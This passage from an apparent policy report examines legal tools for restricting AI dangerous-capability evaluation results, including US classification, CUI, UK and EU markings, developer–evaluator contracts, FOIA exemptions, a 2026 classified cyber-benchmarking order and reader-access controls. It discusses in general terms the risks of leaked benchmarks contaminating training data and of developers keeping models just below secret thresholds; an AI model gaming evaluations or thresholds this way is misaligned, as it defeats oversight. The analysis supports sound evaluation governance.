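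The Department of Energy applied the category to private work in 2001, when it classified information about a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. The penalties are also heavier than those in the executive order. A person who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can face life in prison, and one who has reason to believe that disclosure will have that effect can face ten years. The government may also ask a court to block publication.

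The government used that last power in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and that facts from public sources could become dangerous when assembled.

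In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different, partly because the Pentagon Papers were historical and partly because the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorized an injunction. But in September, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

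The case gives only thin support to the view that Restricted Data can include privately assembled information. One trial judge made a preliminary ruling, and no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The case offers even less help to an official who wants to stop an AI company from publishing a biological or cyber result, because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear data. Hansen's letter also illustrates a practical limit that applies to AI. A court can restrain one developer, but outside researchers with an open-weight model may be able to repeat the test and publish the result.

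### Limits on restricting science

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." This rule would ordinarily protect a general study of how to compare people using a chatbot with people using a search engine. It would probably not protect a measurement of how much a particular model helps with a particular weapon, even if academics did the measuring.

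President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, goes further for federally funded research. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research or industrial development. If national security requires controlling federally funded fundamental research, the government is supposed to classify it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, except as statutes provide.

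Under the directive, an agency that funds fundamental university research on drawing out a model's abilities should either classify the work or leave it open, unless a statute gives it another power. CUI controls that rest only on a regulation or government-wide policy, rather than a statute, could conflict with the directive. But the directive does little for someone testing a developer's unreleased product under a private contract. That work is closer to proprietary research, and the directive gives the evaluator no right to publish it.

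### Controlled unclassified information

An agency can restrict information as controlled unclassified information (CUI) without showing damage to national security. Executive Order 13556 created the CUI system in 2010 to replace the different markings that agencies had devised on their own. In a notice dated September 2, ISOO (2026) confirmed that the order still requires all federal agencies to run a CUI program. The detailed rules are in the eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), part of the online edition of the federal regulations.

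The agency must cite the specific law, regulation or policy that authorizes the control; an agency head's general authority is not enough. Agencies also may not invent their own markings, so a government AI institute could not stamp its unclassified reports "AI-sensitive." It would have to fit each restricted part into a category on an official registry, such as proprietary business information or vulnerabilities in information systems. A finding that a model gives novices useful advice about pathogens may not clearly fit any category.

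CUI leaves the same gap as classification for private test results. It excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or the organization created or holds it for one. So the developer's report on its simulated intrusion is not CUI while it stays in the company's files, even if an identical report by a government laboratory would be.

The CUI rules bind agencies directly, but bind outsiders only through agreements. Whenever feasible, an agency should sign an agreement with any company or university that receives CUI. If it cannot get one but its mission requires it to share the information, it must tell the recipient that the government strongly encourages it to protect the information. A recipient that publishes the information after receiving only this encouragement may not have broken any enforceable promise.

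The penalties for a breach vary for the same reason. Under the eCFR's *CUI Program Management*, agencies can discipline their own staff where they already have the authority, and must apply any penalties in the law that protects the particular category. ISOO requires agencies to tell contractors which information is CUI, how to protect it, how to challenge a marking and what the penalties are. McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a proposed purchasing rule that would extend to virtually all federal contractors the duties to safeguard CUI and report incidents. The rule could cover an AI developer that sells to the government, but only for information that meets the definition of CUI.

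### British and European markings

The UK has three classification levels: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking within the lowest level, for information that needs extra care. According to Pistillo and Stix's summary of British policy, the marking suits information that is not intended for publication, is of at least some interest to hostile actors, and could cause moderate damage if compromised. Officials can use it without showing that disclosure would seriously harm national security. In 2024, Pistillo and Stix believed that the UK institute most likely applied it to material from AI developers, with an additional COMMERCIAL marking.

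A marking such as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE tells officials and contractors how to handle the material, and careless handling can lead to disciplinary action or a contract claim. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some damaging disclosures a crime, but whether it applies depends on the subject and the damage, not the marking. A company that marks its own report OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE gains no extra legal protection.

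EU classified information has four levels: RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. EU institutions can classify information if its unauthorized disclosure would harm the interests of the EU or its member states. For RESTRICTED, the lowest level, it is enough that disclosure could be disadvantageous to those interests. The American order is narrower because it defines national security as national defense or foreign relations. The EU rules bind the institutions' staff and any member states and contractors that receive the information. A breach can lead to disciplinary action or prosecution. Alarming contents alone do not make a company's internal report EU classified information.

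A result can become more restricted when one government shares it with another. Suppose the UK institute gives an American agency an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE report in confidence. Under the Obama administration's order, the report is foreign government information, and officials must presume that its unauthorized disclosure would damage national security. An authorized American official could therefore classify a report that the British government had kept at its lowest classification level.

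A duty of professional secrecy is an alternative to classification. Pistillo and Stix cite the European Securities and Markets Authority, a financial regulator whose staff may disclose confidential company information only in summaries or aggregates that do not identify individual firms. A similar law could bind the staff of an AI institute without requiring anyone to assess the national security damage from releasing each document. Outside evaluators would need their own agreements unless the law covered them too.

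### Contracts between developers and evaluators

A contract is usually the only one of these tools that can restrict a developer's own test results when the government had no part in the testing, unless the results contain Restricted Data. The developer and the evaluator agree on what is confidential, who may see it and what either may publish, without having to show that disclosure would harm the public.

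A contract binds only the parties that accept it. If an evaluator leaks a transcript to a journalist, the developer can sue the evaluator for damages, seek an injunction and end its access to future models. The developer has no contract claim against the journalist, who promised nothing, although trade-secret law may sometimes allow a claim against people who knowingly receive leaked material. Damages are also based on the developer's loss rather than the public's, so a court might award very little for a leak that helped an attacker but did not reduce the developer's sales.

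The greater danger is that the contract will restrict too much. Classification and CUI rules forbid officials from hiding information to avoid embarrassment, but a private contract has no such limit unless the parties add one. A developer whose model every evaluator wants to test can insist on approving all publications. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. But a dangerous capability may not involve a violation, so this protection may not help an evaluator who just thinks the government should know about it.

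Evaluators should therefore negotiate these permissions before testing begins. At a minimum, the contract should list the kinds of material the developer may withhold, let the evaluator publish its overall conclusion, and name a government body that the evaluator may warn about a severe hazard. It can also require background checks, secure computers or audits.

### How markings affect freedom-of-information requests

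Freedom-of-information laws apply to records held by public bodies, so they do not cover a report that stays in a developer's files. They may cover a copy that the developer gives to a government institute. In the United States, an agency can withhold a record requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) only if one of nine statutory exemptions applies.

Proper classification provides a basis for withholding results under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Explanation of FOIA Exemptions and Classification Categories* describes Exemption 1 as applying to information "currently and properly classified" in the interest of national security. Restricted Data can also come under Exemption 3, which covers information that another law specifically protects from release. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information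 from private sources, which will often include a developer's unpublished results.

Marking a document as controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not by itself exempt it from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The National Archives' *What's the distinction between CUI and FOIA* says this directly, and the eCFR rules require agencies to decide whether to release a document based on its content and FOIA's exemptions, whatever its marking. Pistillo and Stix suggest that classifying AI findings, or at least controlling them, would ensure that agencies could withhold them from requesters. Their argument holds for properly classified findings but not for CUI.

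The gap matters most when the government discovers the hazard itself. A developer's confidential report may qualify for Exemption 4. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will too. But if a government institute's own staff find a way past a model's safeguards and mark their report CUI, Exemption 1 does not apply because the report is unclassified, and Exemption 4 may not cover what the staff worked out. The institute may then have to release the finding unless another exemption applies.

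An agency that has treated a report as controlled unclassified information (CUI) may still be able to classify it after a FOIA request arrives. The information must meet the usual conditions for classification and must not have been officially released. The agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision, which must be made separately for each document. Late classification is a useful safeguard against a serious mistake, but an agency that relies on it will have to make a difficult decision under a deadline. It would do better to consider, when it first chooses CUI, how it would answer a FOIA request.

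British officials also cannot withhold a document on the strength of its marking alone. Section 24 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets them withhold information if this is necessary to safeguard national security and the public interest favors it. Other exemptions protect commercial interests and information received in confidence. In the EU, documents classified CONFIDENTIAL or above may be released only with the originator's consent, while RESTRICTED documents are subject to the ordinary exceptions. A confidentiality clause cannot override these laws, so a public institute should not promise a developer complete secrecy.

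### Stronger enforcement or more readers

The case for classification is strongest when one careless or dishonest reader could cause irreversible harm. Agencies vet people before giving them access to classified material and store it on approved systems. Anyone who leaks it can lose their career or go to prison. Pistillo and Stix also point to special access programs, which further restrict selected classified information, and to existing agreements under which governments protect one another's secrets. A contract could reproduce some of the vetting and security, but not the criminal penalties or the FOIA exemption.

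Classification can also keep a result from the people who need it. The engineers who could repair a model's safeguards mostly work for private companies, and many will not have security clearances. Pistillo and Stix propose that governments clear selected employees. This might be enough to fix one flaw, but it would seriously constrain research that needs many outside specialists, especially if some are foreign nationals.

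Officials also tend to classify too much. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which carry an existing classification into new material. With roughly 840 derivative decisions for every original one, a mistake in an original decision can spread widely. It can also take a long time to correct. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the government's final review panel in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines.

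US Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg made a similar complaint in a memo dated October 5, 2026, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He wrote that outdated procedures were producing incorrect classifications and "trapping vital data in stovepipes." Feinberg wants AI tools to help officials classify documents more accurately, and he does not argue for abandoning the system. For now, an evaluator who classifies a result still has to use the existing procedures.

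CUI and contracts avoid much of this difficulty. Under the CUI rules in the eCFR, agencies should share CUI when doing so serves a lawful government purpose and no other restriction prevents it. The recipient does not need a security clearance, so a university team could help test a repair. Under a contract, a developer could involve as many of its engineers as the terms allowed.

The drawback is that protection depends heavily on the recipients. McDermott reported that in July 2026 the Department of War suspended the phase of a security program that would have required outside certification of defense contractors handling controlled unclassified information. Those contractors must still protect the information, but the government will have less independent evidence that they do. A contract can require its own audits, but it cannot by itself make a leak a crime or bind anyone who is not a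 party to it.

These arguments justify classifying a small number of government-held details, such as a working method of causing mass casualties, but not the harmless parts of the same report. If a developer can quickly repair a weakness in one model, giving its engineers the details may reduce the danger more than strict secrecy would.

### A rule for choosing

| Regime | Who imposes it | What they must show | Whom it binds | What a breach can cost | Effect on information requests |
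|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classification | Authorized federal officials | A government stake, a listed category and describable damage to national security | Government staff, contractors and others with authorized access | Dismissal or loss of access, and prison under separate statutes | Exempt if properly classified |
| Restricted Data | Congress, by statute | That the data fit the nuclear definition | Potentially anyone, though the constitutional limits are unsettled | Up to life in prison, or an injunction | Exempt |
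| CUI | Federal agencies | A government link and a law, regulation or policy that permits control | Agencies directly, outsiders by agreement | Discipline, contract remedies or penalties in the underlying law | No exemption from the marking alone |
| OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | UK officials | A need for extra care with OFFICIAL information | Officials and contractors | Discipline or contract remedies, and prosecution in some cases | No exemption from the marking alone |
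| EU classified information | EU institutions and member states | Possible harm to EU or member state interests | Institutions, member states and contractors that receive it | Discipline or prosecution under the applicable law | Originator's consent needed at CONFIDENTIAL and above |
| Contract | Developer and evaluator | Only that both agreed | Those who accept it | Damages, an injunction or loss of access | No exemption by itself, but helps show commercial confidentiality |

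In the United States, the choice can follow a fixed order, with each part of a report considered separately:

1. If the part may contain Restricted Data, the holder should stop circulating it and consult the Department of Energy. A private agreement cannot replace the statutory duties.
2. If the government does not own, produce, commission or control the part, the developer and evaluator should use a contract.
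3. If the government does have such a stake, an authorized official should classify the part only when the official can describe the damage from disclosure and weaker controls would leave a serious risk of it.
4. If classification is unnecessary, the agency should use CUI where an existing category applies, and sign agreements with outside recipients. It should not restrict a part that has no valid ground for restriction.

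For the developer's private intrusion test, this means using a contract to protect all the restricted parts. If a government laboratory later repeats the test and finds a new weakness, it might classify the details of how to get past the safeguards and leave its scores and methods summary unclassified. Before the laboratory starts, it and the developer should agree on how the developer's engineers will get the information they need to fix any weakness, since they may not have clearance to read the laboratory's report.

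## The classified testing framework the United States adopted in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. His order specified who would design the tests and who would judge the results, but left officials to decide who else could see those results and for how long. Officials have published very little since then.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

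Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

The "classified benchmarking process" measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate," but the order doesn't define that phrase or name anyone to apply it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't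 define a covered frontier model either.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If the partners then had the model for a month, the government could have it 60 days before the public did. An earlier draft allowed a 90-day review, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

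The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it over a late or mistaken assessment.

The order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so the order does not classify a study of whether a model helps novices with biology. Even for cyber tests, officials must apply the ordinary legal standard for classification. An NSA assessment could meet that standard, but a developer's private results usually could not.

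### The halt to public reports

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, tested models before release and published some of its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work, but her quoted reply did not address the instruction. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

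The executive order did not require the halt. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives the center's parent institute only a consulting role in the new process. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, so officials could end CAISI's publications without breaking a promise to the public.

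### A finished framework that stayed private

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went over it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said that only companies in the process would receive the details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a concern that other companies might stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

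The order does not require officials to publish the framework, and they kept it private. Five Democratic senators still pressed the administration that day about its "opaque standards" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have let officials explain their public standards without revealing the tests.

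In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and the coalition argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). As of September 10, neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one had happened, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

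### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group sought the unclassified records by September 30. A White House spokesperson replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

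The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from it except that two senior technology officials had been involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the legal authority behind it, the names of trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse.

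On October 30, despite an agreement with the group in September, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The details below come from *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), in which Bot Mutiny, a small news site, describes the government's letter and index.

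| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, another statute, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, another statute, confidential business information |

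The government said it could not separate out any part for release and that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. The phrase "grave damage" does not quite match the standard for any of the three classification levels. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

The national security claim raises the question of when officials classified the framework. If they classified it before the August meeting, any company employee who saw the classified text needed authorization. If they classified it only after Protect Democracy's request, they had to follow the special rules for late classification. They may also have briefed the companies from an unclassified version, in which case it is harder to see why they could not release any of it. The judge can resolve this by reading the seven pages in private.

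The government has a stronger case for withholding parts of those pages than for withholding all of them. Some passages may well deserve protection, especially any that describe how the tests work. But the public executive order already gives the length of the government's review window, and a rule about whom a developer should contact would hardly help an attacker.

By November 8, the testing center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent director. It had not resumed publishing, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to ABC News. Two unnamed former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

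The different kinds of secrecy rest on different evidence:

| Matter | Why outsiders cannot see it | Basis for knowing this |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarking process | The order makes it classified | The order's public text |
| An assessment of a particular model | Officials decide what to share | The order's public text |
| The voluntary framework | Officials declined to publish it, then claimed legal exemptions | Unnamed sources in August, the government's letter in October |
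| The center's model reports | Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing | Unnamed sources for the instruction, though the absence of reports is public |

### The case for secrecy

An adversary who obtained the benchmark could work out which attacks the government would miss. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges this reason for classification. A leak could also contaminate the training data of later models.

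A Semafor columnist defends secrecy by arguing that early access gives the government a head start in cyberattack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway. He adds that the science of testing AI is so immature that the government has little to hide, but immature tests especially need outside criticism.

These arguments for secrecy are persuasive when applied to the tasks, answer keys, transcripts and the government's blind spots, but much weaker when applied to the rules on deadlines or choosing partners, which reveal nothing about how to attack a computer.

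The threshold is a harder case, because a developer that knew where it was could keep a model just below it. But large developers will learn roughly where it is anyway, by submitting several models and seeing which ones count as covered. A secret threshold therefore hides more from a small company that has never submitted a model than from the large companies with the most capable models.

### Criteria, appeals and outside checks

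Outsiders cannot tell how officials set the threshold or choose trusted partners, or whether they do either consistently. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), about 100 organizations had access in early August, with no published eligibility criteria. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives early access to one political party and not the other. The article offers no evidence that this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect without a public list or criteria.

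The order also provides no way to appeal an assessment. Since participation is voluntary, a developer that disagrees with one can in principle release its model anyway. The Brennan Center's analysis found it unclear what would happen if the 30 days ran out before testing finished, or if the testers and the developer disagreed about a fix.

Critics doubt that developers are really free to ignore the government. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led to a 19-day shutdown. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, also called it a "de facto licensing regime."

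The Commerce Department used a separate power against Anthropic before the framework existed, so the episode doesn't prove that the framework is compulsory. But a developer would be foolish to ignore the episode when deciding whether to release a model over the government's objections. De Mooy proposes that developers receive written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and a right to appeal to a different government authority. She would also allow a model to be released when the review period expired, unless officials cited a legal power to restrict it.

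Outside checks are weak too. The order gives the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, no role in the reviews, and it requires no unclassified summary for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and Protect Democracy was able to sue, so Hickok slightly overstated the restriction when she wrote that people would be unable to use FOIA requests to learn the criteria or results. So far, though, the lawsuit has supported her practical point.

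Moving the testing center closer to the White House could weaken its independence, but ABC News also reports an argument that the move could bring the center more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. More money would improve the tests, but someone outside the White House would still be needed to check the conclusions.

The framework may also prevent developers from sharing models with allied governments. This was still unclear in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. Such a restriction could exclude the UK AI Security Institute, one of the few experienced bodies that can check the American results.

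### Secret tests with a public threshold

De Mooy suggests keeping the test content classified while publishing the rule that determines which models the government reviews. American export controls have worked this way for decades. Officials published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that brought a product under the rules, but kept their assessment methods secret. A company could check whether the rules applied to its product without seeing a classified document.

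The easiest public screen for AI is the amount of computation used in training. A previous US federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and publishing it gives an attacker nothing useful.

But computation is only a rough guide to danger. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and fall below the American threshold, although it would be just as dangerous. A developer can also add cyber skills through further training that uses little computation. De Mooy would therefore use computation only to select models for review, alongside dangerous capability evaluations and checks for important changes after training.

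The government could also publish a general description of the capability that makes a model covered. In the earlier example, a developer's model completed all but one stage of a simulated intrusion. If the public threshold were the ability to complete an intrusion without human help, the developer would know its model was close. The practice network and the steps of the attack could remain classified.

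A description like this would be more useful than a score on a secret test, because nobody outside the process could judge how hard the test was. To avoid an attention hazard, the description should give the level of ability and leave out the particular weakness or technique that worries the government.

The comparison with export controls is imperfect because a manufacturer can look up the length of an encryption key, whereas a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do. Some developers would still need the government to tell them whether their model was covered. Even so, this arrangement would address much of the criticism while reducing security only a little, and the arguments for keeping test content secret are not objections to it.

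### Does the order provide for downgrading?

Executive Order 14409 sets no date, event or procedure for downgrading the classification of a test result. Its 30-day and 60-day deadlines apply to agencies' tasks, and its 30-day access period limits how early the government can see a model. None of these time limits ends a restriction on test results. An assessment could therefore remain secret after the developer had fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model.

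The instruction to share assessments "as appropriate" could let officials show a classified assessment to a few people with clearances without downgrading it. The order does not require officials to reconsider its classification level or, if they refuse to share it, to record why.

The order creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which is the closest it comes to a route for releasing results more widely. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. A hospital or bank could get a fix quickly, but the clearinghouse would not release the assessment of the model that found the vulnerability.

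Other rules fill part of the gap. The general classification order sets default periods for declassification, but these do not cover unclassified assessments that officials prefer not to publish. The voluntary framework also includes nondisclosure requirements to protect developers, which may continue after the government declassifies its own findings. The framework may specify when those requirements end, but a developer that has not seen it cannot rely on that.

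The unnamed sources said the halt to CAISI's reports would last only while agencies implemented the order. The framework was finished by the beginning of August, but the center was still not publishing three months later. Officials could argue that implementation was continuing, because nobody had publicly defined what would count as finishing it.

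## Deciding who may read restricted results, and under what conditions

Executive Order 14409 leaves open who may see an assessment. Whoever holds a restricted result has to decide each time someone asks to read it. The result may leak if they are too lenient, but if they are too strict they may turn away an engineer who could have fixed the problem.

### Admitting a reader

The holder can take every request through the same six steps:

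1. State the task. The reader writes down what they intend to do. "Studying AI cyber risk" is too vague to check, but "testing whether a repair blocks this attack on hospital networks" is not.
2. Check need-to-know. The holder works out which parts of the result the task requires and offers only those.
3. Vet the person. The holder confirms the reader's identity and employer, looks for conflicts of interest, and checks that the employer's computers are secure enough.
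4. Choose the form of access, such as a reading room or a briefing.
5. Log its use. The system records who opened what and when, and somebody reads the record.
6. End it. The account expires on a fixed date, and the reader returns or destroys any copies.

The holder of restricted results should establish that a person needs to read them before vetting that person, because background checks are slow and intrusive, and a clean record does not show that someone needs access. The holder should also record why it refused a request. Otherwise a developer could turn away its critics and claim that they had failed vetting.

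Organizations easily forget to end a reader's access. A report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends logins that expire automatically, checklists for departing readers and searches for dormant accounts (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). These measures can't remove what a reader remembers, so the organization holding the results has to address that risk before the person starts reading.

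### Five forms of access

Clearances and confidentiality agreements place conditions on the person reading, while the other forms control how the material reaches that person. A holder can combine both kinds, for example by asking a cleared reader to use a supervised room.

| Form | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Access by people whose history suggests they are disloyal, careless or open to blackmail | It excludes many foreign and private experts, and a cleared person can still leak |
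| Confidentiality agreement | Disclosure by people with something to lose | The holder can usually enforce it only after a leak, and only against those who signed |
| Supervised reading room | Copying and bulk collection | Readers memorize or secretly photograph pages, and travel keeps useful people away |
| Secure remote environment | Downloading and unrecorded use | Someone steals a login, photographs the screen or sets up the system badly |
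| Summary-only briefing | Exposure of the details | The reader cannot check the conclusion or repair the flaw |

Vetting achieves little if approved readers can then make copies. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A confidential report emailed to an approved list could leak in the same way.

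A remote environment prevents easy copying, but its security depends on its logins. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to extract large volumes of data. An attacker who used stolen tokens in an evaluator's system would look like an approved reader unless somebody noticed that the reader was opening unusual files. More elaborate protections can be awkward to use. For example, some secure enclaves, which let outsiders analyze data without seeing all of it, still require every party to be online at once.

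A summary suits readers who need only the conclusion. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the test took five months to build, and the faster model solved it in just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, and the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling." A minister deciding how much to spend on cyber defence could use this summary, but an engineer would need to know which defences failed.

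### Seeing the model and seeing the results

An outside evaluator may ask to use a model, to read about it, or both. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, treats these as separate decisions. Model access ranges from black-box access, where the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, to white-box access, where the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. Model information covers training data, deployment settings, safeguards, and the developer's own evaluation results, for which the paper describes three levels of disclosure.

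| Level | What the developer discloses about its internal evaluations | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Assertions about its test runs, including conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation techniques | The evaluator can learn of contrary evidence, but has to take the developer's word for it |
| Substantial | Methods, how often it ran the tests, sample sizes, confidence intervals, and how much of the subject the tests covered | The evaluator can judge how strong the evidence is |
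| Comprehensive | Full reports, thresholds, red-teaming transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work | The evaluator can check the conclusion and look for mistakes |

At the minimal level, a reader may receive only a yes or no. OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluation organization, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation was useful to METR, but it would not have revealed an error common to both sets of tests.

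Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model and access to information into three packages. Access Level 1 offers black-box access and minimal information, Access Level 3 offers white-box access and comprehensive information, and Access Level 2 falls between them. They designed the packages for people who run tests, and only the information levels also suit someone who just reads finished results. An auditor might need every transcript but no access to the model, while an engineer testing a repair might need one page of the report and deep access to the model. The paper allows such mixtures because it does not require developers to offer every kind of access at the same level.

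Readers need enough time with restricted results, just as evaluators need enough time with a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is less useful to people who don't have time to use it. Someone with one afternoon to read 400 pages of transcripts can't review them properly, even if nothing has been withheld.

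For full transcripts, the paper suggests redacting sensitive material that is not central to the findings and sending the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. An independent reviewer then has to check the redactions.

### What the RUSI matrix says about readers

RUSI's access-risk matrix rates most combinations of eight kinds of access and eight risks as high, medium or low. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix, with Google's support, through workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

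Most of the matrix concerns access to the model or the computers that run it. The row that applies to readers of finished reports covers evaluation data and results. It rates accidental exposure as a high risk. It rates stolen credentials, bypassing the model's safeguards and reconstructing its capabilities as medium risks, and tampering with the model and using it as a weapon as low risks. Hurel and colleagues consider access to evaluation data and results one of the two least risky kinds of access overall.

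If the ratings are right, a holder of restricted results should worry more about careless readers than malicious ones. Staff training and software that blocks accidental sharing may then do more good than longer background checks.

But this row covers everything from an average score to a transcript of a simulated intrusion. A low weaponization rating is plausible for the score but much less so for the transcript. The matrix also leaves the cell for lingering access blank, although a reader whose account stays open could read next year's reports. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and their study excludes government regulators and open-weight models. A holder should therefore rate each part of a report separately and judge for itself whether a government reader might use a finding to attack someone.

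### The chemical accident reading rooms

The United States has already tried to let the public read analyses that could be misused without letting anyone collect them. Many chemical plants must estimate how far chemicals could spread in a worst-case release and send the analysis to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Neighbours have a good reason to read it, but it could also help someone choose a target. In 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which required regulations on who could see the analyses.

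The resulting rules, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), are in the Code of Federal Regulations and were still in force in August 2026.

| Reader | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
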